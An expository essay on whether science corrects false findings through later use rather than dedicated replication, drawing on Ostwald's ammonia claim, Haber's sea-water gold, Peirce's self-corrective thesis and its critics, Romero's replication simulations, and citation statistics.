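# Whether science corrects its errors without dedicated replication

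## The claim that later use exposes false findings

Self-correction in science is the process by which researchers discover that a published result is false and stop relying on it. Many scientists regard it as a hallmark of science, and the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defended a version of the idea in the nineteenth century. There is less agreement about what drives it. Researchers can catch a false result by repeating the study that produced it, but many scientists think this is mostly a waste of effort, because they expect a false result that matters to come to light anyway when other people try to build on it. Whether they are right became a pressing question after large replication projects in psychology. One of these, in 2015, failed to reproduce about 60 percent of the findings it tested. The question also matters for research by AI systems, which may produce results faster than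 anyone can repeat or use them.

### Ostwald's ammonia

In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, announced that he had made ammonia directly from nitrogen and hydrogen. Chemists badly wanted such a process. Crops need nitrogen that is already combined with other elements, and much of the world's supply came from Chilean saltpetre, a mineral deposit that would one day run out. Two years earlier the physicist William Crookes had warned that the world would outgrow its food supply by about 1930 unless chemists learned to capture nitrogen from the air. Ammonia was also a route to explosives. Ostwald applied for a patent and offered the process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks, as the social scientist Paul von Hippel recounts in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*

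The process passed one part nitrogen and three parts hydrogen, under pressure, over hot iron or copper, which was supposed to act as a catalyst, speeding up the reaction without being consumed. BASF asked Carl Bosch, a junior chemist who had joined the company the year before, to reproduce the process. At best, he got a couple of drops of ammonia before the reaction stopped. It should have continued if the nitrogen came from the gas, which was in practically unlimited supply.

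Bosch came to suspect the iron. He put iron wire into two glass tubes, heated them to between 350 and 450 °C, and passed pure hydrogen through one and the mixture of nitrogen and hydrogen through the other. If Ostwald was right, the tube that received no nitrogen should have yielded no ammonia. It yielded 6.2 milligrams, and the tube with the mixture yielded 3.6. The nitrogen came from the metal, which contained a little iron nitride. Bosch then sent for Ostwald's own apparatus, ran pure hydrogen over the iron in it for 25 hours, and collected ammonia again.

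BASF told Ostwald that it could not license the process. Ostwald blamed a "newly hired, inexperienced, know-nothing chemist", but when BASF brought Ostwald in, he could not make the process work either. Hoechst, which had also been negotiating for it, soon reached a similar conclusion. Ostwald withdrew his patent application and turned to a different problem. Nine years later Fritz Haber did synthesize ammonia from the elements. Bosch successfully repeated Haber's experiment and spent the next few years scaling it up for industrial production.

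### The argument from use

The BASF episode illustrates what may be called the argument from use, which holds that false findings come to light because later work that builds on them fails. The full argument has five premises.

1. Researchers build on the findings that matter.
2. Work that builds on a false finding fails.
3. The people doing that work trace the failure to the finding.
4. The failure becomes known to others who might rely on the finding.
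5. Researchers stop relying on the finding soon enough to limit the harm.

If all five hold, nobody needs to repeat studies merely to check them.

All five conditions held at BASF. The company took up Ostwald's finding because synthetic ammonia was worth a fortune. The failure of the process was impossible to overlook, since a factory needs ammonia by the tonne and the iron could release only as much as its nitride allowed. Bosch traced the failure to this contaminant by showing that the iron gave off ammonia even when supplied with hydrogen alone, a result that Ostwald's explanation, clumsy experimental work, could not account for. The news reached Ostwald and the firms bidding for the process, and they dropped it before anyone had built a plant. Little that was sound was lost, because Ostwald's patent application had also recommended high pressure, a metal catalyst with a large surface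 and recirculation of the gas, and the process that eventually worked used the same ideas.

Defenders of the argument could draw more support from this case than they usually do. A chemist who only wanted to know whether Ostwald's observation was repeatable might have repeated it with similarly contaminated iron, seen ammonia, and accepted the result. But BASF needed a continuing yield, which the process could not provide.

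A sceptic could fairly reply that Bosch's work looks a lot like checking, since BASF had him reproduce the process before paying for it, and his decisive experiments were meant only to find out what was wrong. The episode is still a case of use because BASF paid for the checking in order to manufacture ammonia. Without that plan, the company would have had no reason to assign a chemist to Ostwald's claim.

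The argument also needs all five premises to hold, so it is weaker than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds four times in five when the earlier steps have succeeded. Later use would then expose only about a third of false findings (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even though each premise is true most of the time.

### Haber's gold

Haber's attempt to extract gold from sea water is a less flattering case. The Treaty of Versailles left Germany owing 132 billion gold marks in reparations, and Haber, by then a Nobel laureate, set out to help pay them with the gold. Accounts of the figures differ, but in von Hippel's version, a nineteenth-century article had put the concentration at 65 micrograms per litre. Haber's laboratory devised several extraction methods, one of which would have paid for itself at that concentration, and his backers built him a laboratory aboard an ocean liner.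 At sea in 1923, he found less than a ten-thousandth of the gold he expected.

Use did expose the error here, but it took years because most of Haber's work never depended on the false number. A method for precipitating gold from water can work in the laboratory however little gold the ocean contains, so repeated laboratory successes did not reveal the error. The number began to matter only when Haber measured the gold in the open sea, and by then the effort and money had been spent.

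Later use also did not correct the number very well. Discover's *6 Times We Tried to Extract Gold from Seawater* cites a 1990 study that found about one gram of dissolved gold in every 100 million tons of Atlantic and Pacific water. By that figure, the estimate of 65 micrograms per litre was roughly six million times too high, and Haber's own lower measurements also seem to have been too high. They were still low enough to end the commercial project, and a prospective gold miner did not need a more accurate number.

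Von Hippel concludes that Haber should have begun by confirming the published estimates. Whether that is good advice in general depends on the chance *p* that a finding is false, the extra loss *L* if its falsity emerges only through use, and the expense *c* of checking it beforehand. Checking first is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. At BASF *L* was small, because the failure appeared at the first serious trial. For Haber it was years of work and a floating laboratory. A defender of the argument from use can answer that Haber's backers knowingly took the risk and bore the loss themselves, but that answer suits investors better than patients. In any case, the argument relies heavily on the phrase "soon enough" in premise 5, which amounts to the claim that *L* is small for most findings that people use.

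### Errors, uses and corrections

In *Errors in Science*, published in Sensible Medicine, Jon Agley, Sarah Deemer and David Allison count plainly wrong procedures, misreported findings and invalid reasoning as errors. Ostwald's error was in his reasoning, since the ammonia was real but he was wrong about where its nitrogen came from. A finding can also be false without any such error, because a sound experiment sometimes gives a false result by chance. The argument from use covers both cases, because a process that does not work will fail when people use it, whatever the cause.

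Using a finding means relying on it in later work as a premise, method, material or starting point. BASF used Ostwald's finding as a method, and Haber used the gold estimate as a premise. Citing a finding is not enough to count as using it. Agley, Deemer and Allison describe a 2023 review that credited school gardening with improving body mass index, although some of the studies it cited had not measured body mass index and others had found no change in it. A 2025 review then cited the 2023 review as evidence of benefit. Both reviews could be written whether or not gardening improved body mass index, so the error caused no failure that would have exposed it.

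Dedicated replication means repeating a study to check its result. A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different procedure. A direct replication of Ostwald's claim would have meant passing the same gases over the same sort of iron at the same temperature. A conceptual replication might have used nickel instead. If the nickel had produced nothing, Ostwald could have said that nickel is a poor catalyst, and the original claim would have stood.

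A formal correction is a public change to the record, such as a retraction, an erratum (a notice that a published paper contains a mistake) or a published comment. In an organic correction, researchers stop relying on a finding without any public notice. Everyone in the field may know that the result is unreliable, but a newcomer reading the journals would have no way to tell.

The term "self-correcting" can mean that someone finds the errors, that the published record changes, or that researchers change their minds. At BASF, researchers changed their minds almost as soon as the error was discovered. But a company can also find an error and tell no one, and researchers can keep citing a finding after a failed replication is published. Von Hippel notes that they cite such findings as often as ones that held up. The argument from use requires that someone find the error and that researchers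 change their beliefs. It doesn't require a formal correction, as long as researchers learn of the error some other way.

### Trust in use and its critics

Scientists who trust later use to correct errors hold that people who need an important finding will check it when they use it. Von Hippel's friends in the natural sciences describe their fields this way. They admit that nobody can replicate some results, but say these are mostly in obscure areas where only one laboratory has the equipment and others have little interest. On this view, most of the errors that survive do no harm.

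John Ioannidis, who works on medicine and statistics at Stanford, argues in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012) that correction does not happen by default. He grants that properly conducted science may approach the truth in the very long run, but this leaves open how long that takes and what share of findings is correct in the meantime. That share can be anywhere from nothing to everything, and it can fall as well as rise. He gives the example of phrenology, the practice of reading character from bumps on the skull, which dominated neuropsychology in the nineteenth century. Phrenologists constantly used their doctrine on patients without exposing its errors, presumably because a mistaken reading of someone's character is not as obvious as a chemical reaction that fails to produce ammonia.

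Ioannidis calls it a very weak argument that science must be getting things right because computers compute and aircraft fly. An Egyptian priest could have made the same argument from fire and the wheel. Progress may also have other causes. Sanitation and housing, for example, may have done more than medicine to lengthen lives. And the number of correct findings can grow while their share of all findings falls. If a field has 100 correct findings and 50 wrong ones, and the correct ones double while the wrong ones triple, it ends with 200 correct and 150 wrong, and the correct share drops from 67 to 57 percent.

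A defender of the argument from use can concede that many published findings are false and still maintain that the ones aircraft design relies on are true. To refute the argument, a critic has to show that people rely on false findings without noticing the errors, or that they notice too late.

Ioannidis sorts findings by whether the original result was true and by what a replication then showed:

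| Original finding | Replication gets it right | Replication gets it wrong | No replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Optimal | False nonreplication | Unconfirmed discovery |
| False | Self-correcting | Perpetuated fallacy | Unchallenged fallacy |

Ioannidis suspects that perpetuated and unchallenged fallacies make up most of the evidence in circulation in several fields, including many areas of psychology. He treats a false finding that nobody has replicated as unchallenged. Those who trust later use to expose errors disagree, because they think every project that relies on a finding challenges it. If they are right, far fewer unreplicated fallacies last than he fears.

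How well later projects expose false findings depends partly on the kind of error. Random slips, such as two transposed digits in a table, go in different directions and tend to partly cancel out as studies accumulate. Agley, Deemer and Allison point to other errors that spread. One team publishes with a faulty method, and other teams adopt it because the first "got away with it". Or a whole field assumes that what it studies is good for people, and its mistakes are all biased in the same direction. There is no particular reason to expect later studies to fail if they rely on the same method or assumption.

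### When correction is fast

Von Hippel proposes that a field corrects itself quickly when its findings have important practical applications and its experiments are closely controlled. BASF could not overlook an error to spare Ostwald's feelings, because a false process would have made no ammonia and earned no royalties for anyone. Close control meant that the failure had to have a cause someone could find. Chemists are expected to state the temperature, pressure and catalyst, so if another chemist meets those conditions and gets a different result, somebody has made a mistake. By contrast, when a social programme fails in a new town, its advocates can always attribute the failure to something about the town.

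The two conditions support different parts of the argument from use. Practical application gives people a reason to build on a finding and makes failure hard to ignore, while close control lets them trace the failure to its source. Neither condition gives much support to premise 4, because a company that has spent its own money learning that a process is worthless may see no reason to tell its competitors.

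Ostwald's case is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it is only one case. Von Hippel also cites cold fusion. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have achieved nuclear fusion without extreme heat, and within six months critics had found inconsistencies in the results and several laboratories had reported failing to reproduce them. Those laboratories were repeating the experiment to see whether it worked, so the episode supports dedicated replication at least as much as it supports correction through use. Haber's gold counts against the hypothesis, at least if use is supposed to guarantee quick correction. The application was highly practical and chemists could measure the concentration of gold in water, yet the correction took years. Medicine is also a difficult case for the hypothesis because, as a reader of von Hippel's essay objected, it is a natural science and has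 been notoriously slow to correct itself. Von Hippel could answer that patients vary in ways that reagents do not, so medical findings are put to use without the same control over conditions.

Famous corrections are also a biased sample, because they leave out the errors that nobody ever exposed. A proper test of von Hippel's conditions would therefore need obscure cases in which a false finding survived years of use, above all in closely controlled laboratory work of obvious practical value.

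## Peirce's thesis that inquiry corrects itself in the long run

Case histories can show at most that science sometimes corrects its errors. Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who worked as a scientist for nearly thirty years, argued that inquiry is bound to correct them if people persist in it. Anyone who says the truth will come out in the end is relying on something like his argument. Whether his reasoning also supports the argument from use depends on what he meant by inquiry and how long correction may take.

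### What Peirce wanted to justify

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. However many tides have risen on time, it does not follow logically that the next one will, so philosophers have long asked what justifies expecting it to. Most logicians of Peirce's day answered that nature is uniform. Peirce thought this absurd as a general claim about nature and looked for the justification in the method of induction itself. In a 1903 passage on what makes an argument sound, printed in his *Collected Papers* under the heading *Logical Goodness*, he wrote that an inductive conclusion may be more or less wrong at any stage, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error".

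The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, stresses that Peirce vouched for a procedure, not for any particular conclusion. He thought it made no sense to ask how probable it is that matter consists of atoms, since an answer would require statistics from many different universes. But he thought one could say how often a way of reasoning leads to correct conclusions in this universe. On this view, a false conclusion does not discredit the method, as long as the method will reveal the error.

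Lin, in *Convergence to the Truth*, points out that the thesis would be trivial if "true" just meant "whatever inquirers end up believing". Peirce sometimes wrote as if it did, but Lin finds strong evidence that he was a realist about truth. Bakalis (2010), in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*, quotes a passage in which Peirce wrote of real things "whose character is entirely independent of our opinions about them". On that reading, an entire field can agree on something and be wrong, so the thesis is a substantial claim.

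### Three kinds of induction

Peirce did not think that all induction corrects itself in the same way. According to *A Note on Charles Peirce's Theory of Induction*, he first distinguished three kinds of induction in papers written between 1901 and about 1905.

Crude induction, which Peirce also called the "pooh-pooh argument", concludes that something never happens because nobody has a well-established instance of it. His example in *A Neglected Argument* (1908) is the opinion of eighteenth-century scientists that no stones fall from the sky, which collapsed towards the end of the century. Only this sort of collapse can correct crude induction, and there is no sign of error beforehand. Peirce thought people could not get through ordinary life without it, but he did not count it as scientific.

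In qualitative induction, a scientist derives predictions from a hypothesis and tests them. The evidence is weak if the predictions only extend the observations that suggested the hypothesis. It is much stronger if they concern something of a different kind that would be surprising if the hypothesis were false. Scientists must judge how surprising it would be. When they can quantify this, as in estimating a proportion from a random sample, Peirce called the induction quantitative or statistical.

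Peirce believed that both qualitative and quantitative induction correct themselves gradually. Each new instance leads to a new estimate of how much truth there is in the hypothesis, and if people keep testing, the error will eventually fall below any given size and stay there.

Someone who trusts a published finding because nobody has reported a problem with it is reasoning by crude induction. As Mayo explains, the absence of contrary evidence gives a claim little support unless there is reason to think such evidence would probably have turned up if the claim were false. The five premises of the argument from use are meant to supply that reason.

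### Drawing from an urn

The thesis is clearest for an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls, a problem Peirce discussed in 1878. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Lin spells out the guarantee Peirce obtained from the law of large numbers. For any margin of error above zero and any probability below 1, there is a sample size beyond which the estimate will fall within that margin of the true proportion with at least that probability.

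Suppose that 60 percent of the balls are white. The typical error of an estimate from *n* draws is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true proportion. For 100 draws this is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and after 10,000 draws the error is about half a percentage point. Drawing more balls improves the estimate even if nobody suspects that the early one was wrong.

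Now suppose the white balls are slightly larger, so a hand reaching into the urn is twice as likely to pick any given white ball as any given black one. The chance of drawing white is then (2 × 0.6)/(2 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.75, and the estimate converges on 75 percent.

| Draws | Typical error, fair drawing (points) | Typical error, biased drawing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 15.6 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
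| 10,000 | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 15.0 |

A million biased draws give a worse estimate than a hundred fair ones. They are also more misleading, because repeated large samples will all give almost exactly 75 percent, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Repeating Ostwald's experiment with the same contaminated iron would have misled chemists in the same way.

Peirce was aware of the problem, and considered the effect of making part of a population twice as likely to be selected. According to Mayo, he replied that this makes the conclusion less definite without necessarily destroying it. The urn example partly supports him. If the person drawing knows that neither colour is more than twice as easy to pick up as the other, a sample with 75 percent white balls implies a true proportion between 60 and 86 percent. The bias also does less damage near the extremes. If 98 percent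 of the balls were white, the estimate would converge on 99 percent. But someone has to know roughly how large the bias could be, and they can't learn that by drawing more balls.

Peirce's other safeguard was to sample again by a different method, which would probably err in a different way. If the two results nearly agree, they are presumably close to the truth. In the case of the urn, someone could tip the balls onto a table and count them. Peirce also gave an example from the census, which Mayo retells. A statistician compiling a mortality table from census returns will notice far more men claiming to be 21 than 20, although false ages otherwise tend to be round numbers. Young men like to pass for older than they are, so the statistician can estimate how many of those claiming to be 21 are really 20 and correct the table. The statistician finds the error by comparing the returns with the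 ages normally found in a population. Collecting more returns would only bring in more false ages.

The plausibility of Peirce's thesis therefore depends largely on what he meant by "the same method". If it means drawing from the urn again in the same way, the thesis is false whenever the drawing is biased. If it includes checking the procedure and trying others, the thesis is much more plausible, but correction then requires someone to suspect the procedure and an alternative without the same bias.

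### Laudan's charge that Peirce trivialized the thesis

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that even the fair urn proves much less than Peirce needed. In *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, Laudan (1981) places Peirce in an older tradition whose members had hoped for more. In 1749 the physician David Hartley compared scientific method to the rule of false position in arithmetic, which uses a wrong guess to calculate the right answer. For example, to find a number that makes 15 when a quarter of it is added, one can guess 4. That gives 5, a third of the required total, so the answer is three times the guess, or 12.

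Laudan charges that Peirce asserted the old thesis that science in general corrects itself, but argued for it only in the easier, quantitative case, where the procedure that shows an estimate to be off also supplies its replacement. A test that refutes a theory does not supply a better one. Bosch used glass tubes to show that Ostwald was wrong about where his nitrogen came from, but the result did not show how to make ammonia.

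Mayo notes that Laudan distinguished a strong and a weak version of the thesis. Both hold that scientific method will refute a false theory in the long run. The strong version adds that science has a method for finding a replacement closer to the truth. The weak version adds only that scientists have techniques for telling whether a proposed replacement is closer. The history of ammonia fits the weak version. Nine years passed before another chemist, Haber, had a process that worked, but BASF could then tell that it was better than Ostwald's.

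The argument from use requires less than either version of the thesis. It requires only that researchers find out that a finding is false and stop relying on it, which they can do without a replacement. Laudan's objection about missing replacements therefore leaves the argument mostly intact. His objection about the urn is more serious, because most findings that people build on are claims that something works or that one thing causes another, and a theorem about proportions doesn't guarantee that later work will refute such claims when they are false.

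Peirce's later writings contain a partial answer to Laudan. Bakalis reports that from 1903 Peirce held that induction corrects errors only together with deduction and abduction, his name for forming hypotheses. Abduction would provide the replacement theories. Bakalis defends a revised form of this view and applies it to the replacement of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning bodies gave off, by Lavoisier's oxygen theory. Critics regard this reliance on abduction as a matter of faith, since nobody has shown that scientists' guesses must eventually include the right one. Nicholas Rescher, in a 1978 study of Peirce's philosophy of science, observed that no part of it had drawn harsher criticism, even from sympathetic readers, than the attempt to justify induction by self-correction.

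### Mayo's reply

Mayo thinks much of this criticism rests on a misunderstanding of the long run. For Mayo, a test's reliability now depends on how often it would mislead people if they hypothetically repeated it many times, exactly as it was performed, with the same number of observations. Critics instead picture a single sample growing from ten observations towards infinity while the estimate approaches the truth. If ten well-calibrated scales all show that a person has gained no weight, that is good evidence, because ten such scales would hardly ever all miss a real gain. More weighings would bring the average closer to the true weight, but the strength of the evidence from the first ten doesn't depend on that.

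Mayo develops this into the idea of a severe test. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well had the hypothesis been false. Her example is a set of large randomized trials in which women who took hormone replacement therapy for more than five years had more breast cancer than women who did not. The difference was significant at the 0.001 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large at most one time in a thousand. Mayo therefore says that the hypothesis of increased risk passed with a severity of 0.999.

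Severity depends on how researchers arrived at a result as well as on the result itself. Suppose a team looks at twenty possible benefits of hormone therapy, picks the most impressive improvement, and reports it as significant at the 5 percent level. If the therapy has no benefits, the chance of finding at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If that improvement is in memory, the hypothesis that the therapy improves memory has passed a test with a severity of only about 0.36, although the published figure looks the same as if the team had tested memory alone.

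On this account, self-correction means that a further severe test will probably reveal a wrong conclusion. A fluke that is significant at the 5 percent level will recur in only one repetition in twenty. But a failed repetition is informative only if the test was likely to find a real effect. If the groups are large enough to detect one 95 percent of the time, a non-significant result is 19 times as likely when there is no effect as when there is one (0.95/0.05). If they are large enough to detect it only 40 percent of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.6 (0.95/0.60), and researchers could reasonably go on believing in the effect.

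This makes a better case for Peirce than the urn does, since it applies to hypotheses as well as proportions and does not require an infinite sample. But it still depends on someone running the test. If there is a one-in-fifty chance each year that someone will test a false finding, and the test catches the error 95 percent of the time, the error will last about 53 years on average. A test that catches the error only half the time, but that someone runs every year, would expose it in two years on average, provided the tests do not all miss it for the same reason. Confidence that an error will come to light therefore requires knowing how often people test the finding as well as how severely, and ordinary use may be a far less severe test than a purpose-built experiment.

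Peirce took the testing for granted because he defined induction as the experimental testing of a theory. He also described scientists who pick a hypothesis's least likely predictions to test. In Mayo's account, researchers would discover a fluke through replication, by finding that they could rarely get the result again. Peirce's thesis thus gives more direct support to people who want scientists to check findings than to people who think checking is unnecessary.

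### Romero's simulated communities

In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?* (2016), the philosopher Felipe Romero asked whether a community that does replicate experiments would end up with the truth. He simulated scientists who repeat an experiment and combine the results by meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies. Romero and Sprenger describe and extend the model in *Scientific self-correction* (2020). They test whether the pooled estimate converges on the true effect as exact replications accumulate. They argue that if it doesn't converge even then, broader claims that science corrects itself are hard to believe.

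Each simulated experiment compares two groups. The size of the effect is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, and it is either zero or 0.41, a typical value in behavioural research. The pooling gives more weight to more precise experiments. Three social conditions vary:

- Resources: each group has either 156 people, enough to detect the real effect 95 percent of the time, or 36 people, enough to detect it 40 percent of the time.
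- Bias: scientists either report effects in both directions or suppress the negative ones, which contradict what they expect.
- Publication norms: journals either publish everything or only results that are significant at the 5 percent level.

With two possible true effects, this makes 16 scenarios. The table gives the pooled estimates after 25 published experiments when the scientists use conventional significance tests.

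| What stays unpublished | True effect 0.41 | True effect zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accurate | Accurate |
| Negative effects | Accurate | Too high |
| Non-significant results | About 0.65 with small groups | Right on average, but erratic |
| Both | About 0.65 with small groups | About 0.25 with large groups, 0.55 with small ones |

Small groups alone do no lasting harm, because pooling results makes up for them. Suppressing negative effects matters little when the true effect is 0.41, since few experiments come out negative. When the true effect is zero, suppression removes half of the results and leaves a spurious positive effect of roughly 0.09 with large groups and 0.19 with small ones.

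Publishing only significant results is harmful mainly in combination with the other conditions. With 36 people per group, an estimated effect has to reach about 0.47 to be significant. If negative effects also never reach the journals, every published estimate is at least that large, and so is their average, no matter how many more experiments are run. The replications converge on the wrong value, as the biased draws from the urn do. Large groups mostly prevent this bias when there is a real effect, because nearly all the experiments reach significance, but they don't prevent it when there is no effect.

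Romero concludes that self-correction depends on how statistical methods interact with the social structure of the community using them. The same method converges in one community and fails in another, so examining the method alone is not enough.

The damage can also be reduced without publishing every result. Romero and Sprenger found that conventional estimates become fairly accurate once journals publish as few as 20 to 30 percent of the non-significant results. They also found that estimates improve if scientists use Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish strong evidence of no effect from weak evidence either way, and only the weak evidence goes unpublished. They acknowledge that this remedy works only if journals are willing to publish strong evidence of no effect.

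Bruner and Holman (2018) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same problem. In *Self-Correction in Science*, they think Romero misunderstands self-correction, and argue that a community can correct itself if its members want the truth and are committed to developing new methods of inference. Their 2019 version compares meta-analytic techniques in the presence of publication bias, which is close in spirit to Peirce's census. A statistician who sees dozens of small studies just above the threshold for significance and none below it can infer that some are missing and adjust the estimate. Romero's scenarios show what happens when nobody does that. The dispute is then largely about whether real communities have people who will make these adjustments, and simulations cannot settle that.

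Romero's result does not refute the argument from use, because scientists in the model only repeat an experiment and readers learn the average; nobody uses the finding. A company that built a product on a reported effect of 0.55 might well notice that the product did not work if the true effect was zero. But the model counts against an assumption on the other side of the debate, that enough replication guarantees the truth. The simulated community could still be badly wrong after twenty-five published repetitions, which is far more than most findings will ever receive.

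### The length of the long run

Even where inquiry converges, Peirce's thesis puts no limit on how long that takes. Hans Reichenbach, who took up Peirce's approach in the 1930s, defended induction without assuming that it will succeed. He argued that if the frequency of an event settles down to a limit, people who keep estimating it from the observed frequency will eventually find that limit, and if it never settles down, no method will find one, so they lose nothing by using induction. Rudolf Carnap objected in 1945 that this gives no guidance for the short run. A person could answer "50 percent" for the first million draws from every urn, then switch to the observed proportion, and that rule would also converge.

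Lin reports how Peirce's successors have answered Carnap, using the question of whether all ravens are black. The assumption is that anyone who keeps looking will eventually see a non-black raven if there is one. Ideally, a method would guarantee a correct answer after a fixed number of observations, but no method does, since the next raven may always be the first that isn't black. A method can still guarantee that it will reach the truth after some number of observations, which may differ between possible worlds. Lin also requires stability, meaning that a method never abandons the truth once it has it. Someone who stops believing that all ravens are black after seeing another black raven would be abandoning a truth if all ravens are in fact black. Stability rules this out from the first observation onwards, which answers Carnap's objection.

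But it specifies only what people should conclude from the ravens they have seen, not how many they will have to see before a mistake comes to light. The urn is untypical because the number of draws needed can be calculated in advance. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than a quarter, about 9,600 fair draws are enough to come within one percentage point of the true proportion of white balls 95 percent of the time, whatever that proportion is. There may be no such number for the claim that a drug is safe or a process is reliable, because the exception can lie in a kind of patient or a range of temperatures that nobody has tried. Convergence alone therefore does not support premise 5 of the argument from use, that researchers stop relying on a false finding soon enough to limit the harm.

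Peirce also never said who would do the testing. His inquirer was a community without definite limits, which can wait as long as it takes. Actual researchers have careers and budgets to consider, and the thesis gives none of them a reason to run the next test. Romero's *The Social Epistemology of Scientific Self-Correction* (2016) proposes a division of labour for replication as a remedy. Defenders of the argument from use think no such arrangement is necessary because people who want to build on a finding will test it for their own purposes, but that can only be true of findings that somebody wants to build on.

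## Findings that nobody builds on

The first premise of the argument from use is that researchers build on the findings that matter. This would be true by definition if a finding mattered only when somebody built on it, so the premise needs a separate standard of what matters, such as whether a false finding could harm patients or distort a later review. Later work cannot expose errors in findings it never uses, and there may be a great many of those.

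### Papers without citations

A search for the source of the popular claim that 90 percent of academic papers are never cited found no study with a figure that high, according to Social Science Space's *How few papers ever get cited* (2014). Two news articles in *Science* in 1990 and 1991 did report that 47 percent of items in science journals, 75 percent in the social sciences and 98 percent in the arts and humanities had no citations. But as Nicolaisen and Frandsen note in *Zero Impact* (2019), those counts included letters, meeting abstracts, editorials and obituaries, so they don't measure how many research papers go uncited.

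Nicolaisen and Frandsen made a much larger count, using Scopus, a database of research publications. Of 29.5 million documents from 1996 to 2015 in seven subject areas, 7.5 million had not been cited by December 2018. Journal articles were more likely to have been cited than notes, letters and most conference papers. The table gives the percentage of articles from 1996 and from 2015 that had no citations.

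| Subject area | Articles from 1996 | Articles from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and humanities | 21 | 46 |
| Social sciences | 21 | 30 |
| Engineering | 28 | 22 |
| Medicine | 22 | 22 |
| Computer science | 22 | 19 |
| Mathematics | 18 | 24 |
| Physics and astronomy | 13 | 14 |

The articles from 2015 had been out for only three years. After 22 years, articles in the humanities were no more likely to lack citations than articles in medicine. But slow reception may not be the whole explanation. The uncited share in the humanities jumps from 19 percent for 2001 to 33 percent for 2002, when the number of articles in the database rose by almost half. Scopus had probably added journals that attract fewer citations.

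The share of papers that go uncited varies more between narrower fields. Times Higher Education reported that 3 percent of papers published on catalysis in 2012 still had no citations several years later, compared with 75 percent in literature and literary theory. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) cites an estimate of 44.8 percent for computer science after five years, but finds only 1.5 percent in its own sample of papers on computer systems. The share also depends on the database used. For medicine after five years, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) found 12 percent in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, while *Research Explosion* (2023) gives 23 percent.

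The share of articles that go uncited has fallen over time. In *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) counted the citations each article received within ten years, excluding self-citations. They found that 34 percent of articles from 1980 had none, compared with 11 percent of those from 2010. Larivière and colleagues took the decline as a sign that science is using published knowledge more efficiently.

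A less flattering explanation for the fall in the share of uncited papers is that reference lists have grown longer. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2008), in *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions*, reproduced a century of data by assuming that authors cite recent papers more or less at random. In their model, the share of papers without a citation after two years is e^(−βR/A), where *A* is the number of papers published in a year, *R* is the number of references available to cite them, and β is a constant of about 0.015. Doubling the references per paper squares this share, so 40 percent becomes 16 percent even if nobody reads more than before. The average reference list almost doubled in length between 1980 and 2004.

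Whether a paper goes uncited also depends on chance. Golosovsky (2020), in *Uncited papers are not unread*, followed papers published in 1984 for up to 28 years, after which 7.1 percent in physics, 14 percent in economics and 26 percent in mathematics still had no citations. In Golosovsky's model, each paper has a fixed appeal that sets its average citation rate. A paper with an expected total of two citations has an e⁻², or 14 percent, chance of getting none. The model fits the data well, which suggests that uncited papers are not a separate class of worthless work. But it contains no information about reading, so it does not establish the title's claim that uncited papers are read.

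### Citing, reading and relying

People can read a paper without citing it. An engineer may adopt a published method and never write a paper about it, so citation counts would miss that use. Mendeley, a program in which researchers store papers, provides some evidence of such readers. *On the relationships between bibliographic characteristics of scientific documents* (2017) reports that users had saved 81.7 percent of publications in the social sciences and humanities, while only 64.1 percent had a citation. But people don't always read the papers they save. *A multi-dimensional analysis of usage counts, Mendeley readership, and citations* (2024) reports a survey of 860 Mendeley users, in which 55 percent kept a library there and said they had read, or planned to read, at least half of it. Nobody has counted unread papers as well as uncited ones.

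Authors also cite papers they have not read. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how often this happens from misprints in citations of a 1973 physics paper. Of its 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared in 78 papers. Two people who each mistype one digit of a page number will rarely make the same mistake, so most of the 196 citers must have copied the reference from another paper. If the 45 who first made each mistake had read the physics paper and the other 151 had not, then 45/196, or 23 percent, had read it. Allowing for mistakes that people introduce while copying lowers the estimate to between 17 and 22 percent.

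Simkin and Roychowdhury counted people as readers even if they had only consulted the original or a reliable database. Even so, the estimate may be too low, because a person can read a paper and still copy the reference. They considered this rare before the internet, when copying a reference by hand took as much effort as typing it from the original. Their report started a debate about this, as they recall in *An introduction to the theory of citing*. The method also works only for famous papers, because citations to other papers contain too few misprints, and researchers may know a famous result from textbooks.

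For *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed 9,380 researchers who had published papers in 2015. Each rated how much one or two of their paper's references had influenced the research. For 54 percent of references the influence was minor at most, such as an added sentence in the discussion. The researchers did not find about 42 percent of the references until analysis, writing or peer review, too late for them to have been the project's starting point. Researchers can still rely on a reference like this to support a premise, so low influence does not prove that nobody used the finding. But the results suggest that citation counts greatly overstate how much researchers build on each other's work.

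Citation counts overstate influence most for obscure papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that a paper's only citation has a 6 percent chance of reflecting a major influence, such as on the choice of theory or method, compared with 16 percent for a citation of a paper with 1,000 citations. Suppose a paper has five citations, each with an independent 8 percent chance of reflecting a major influence. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34 percent.

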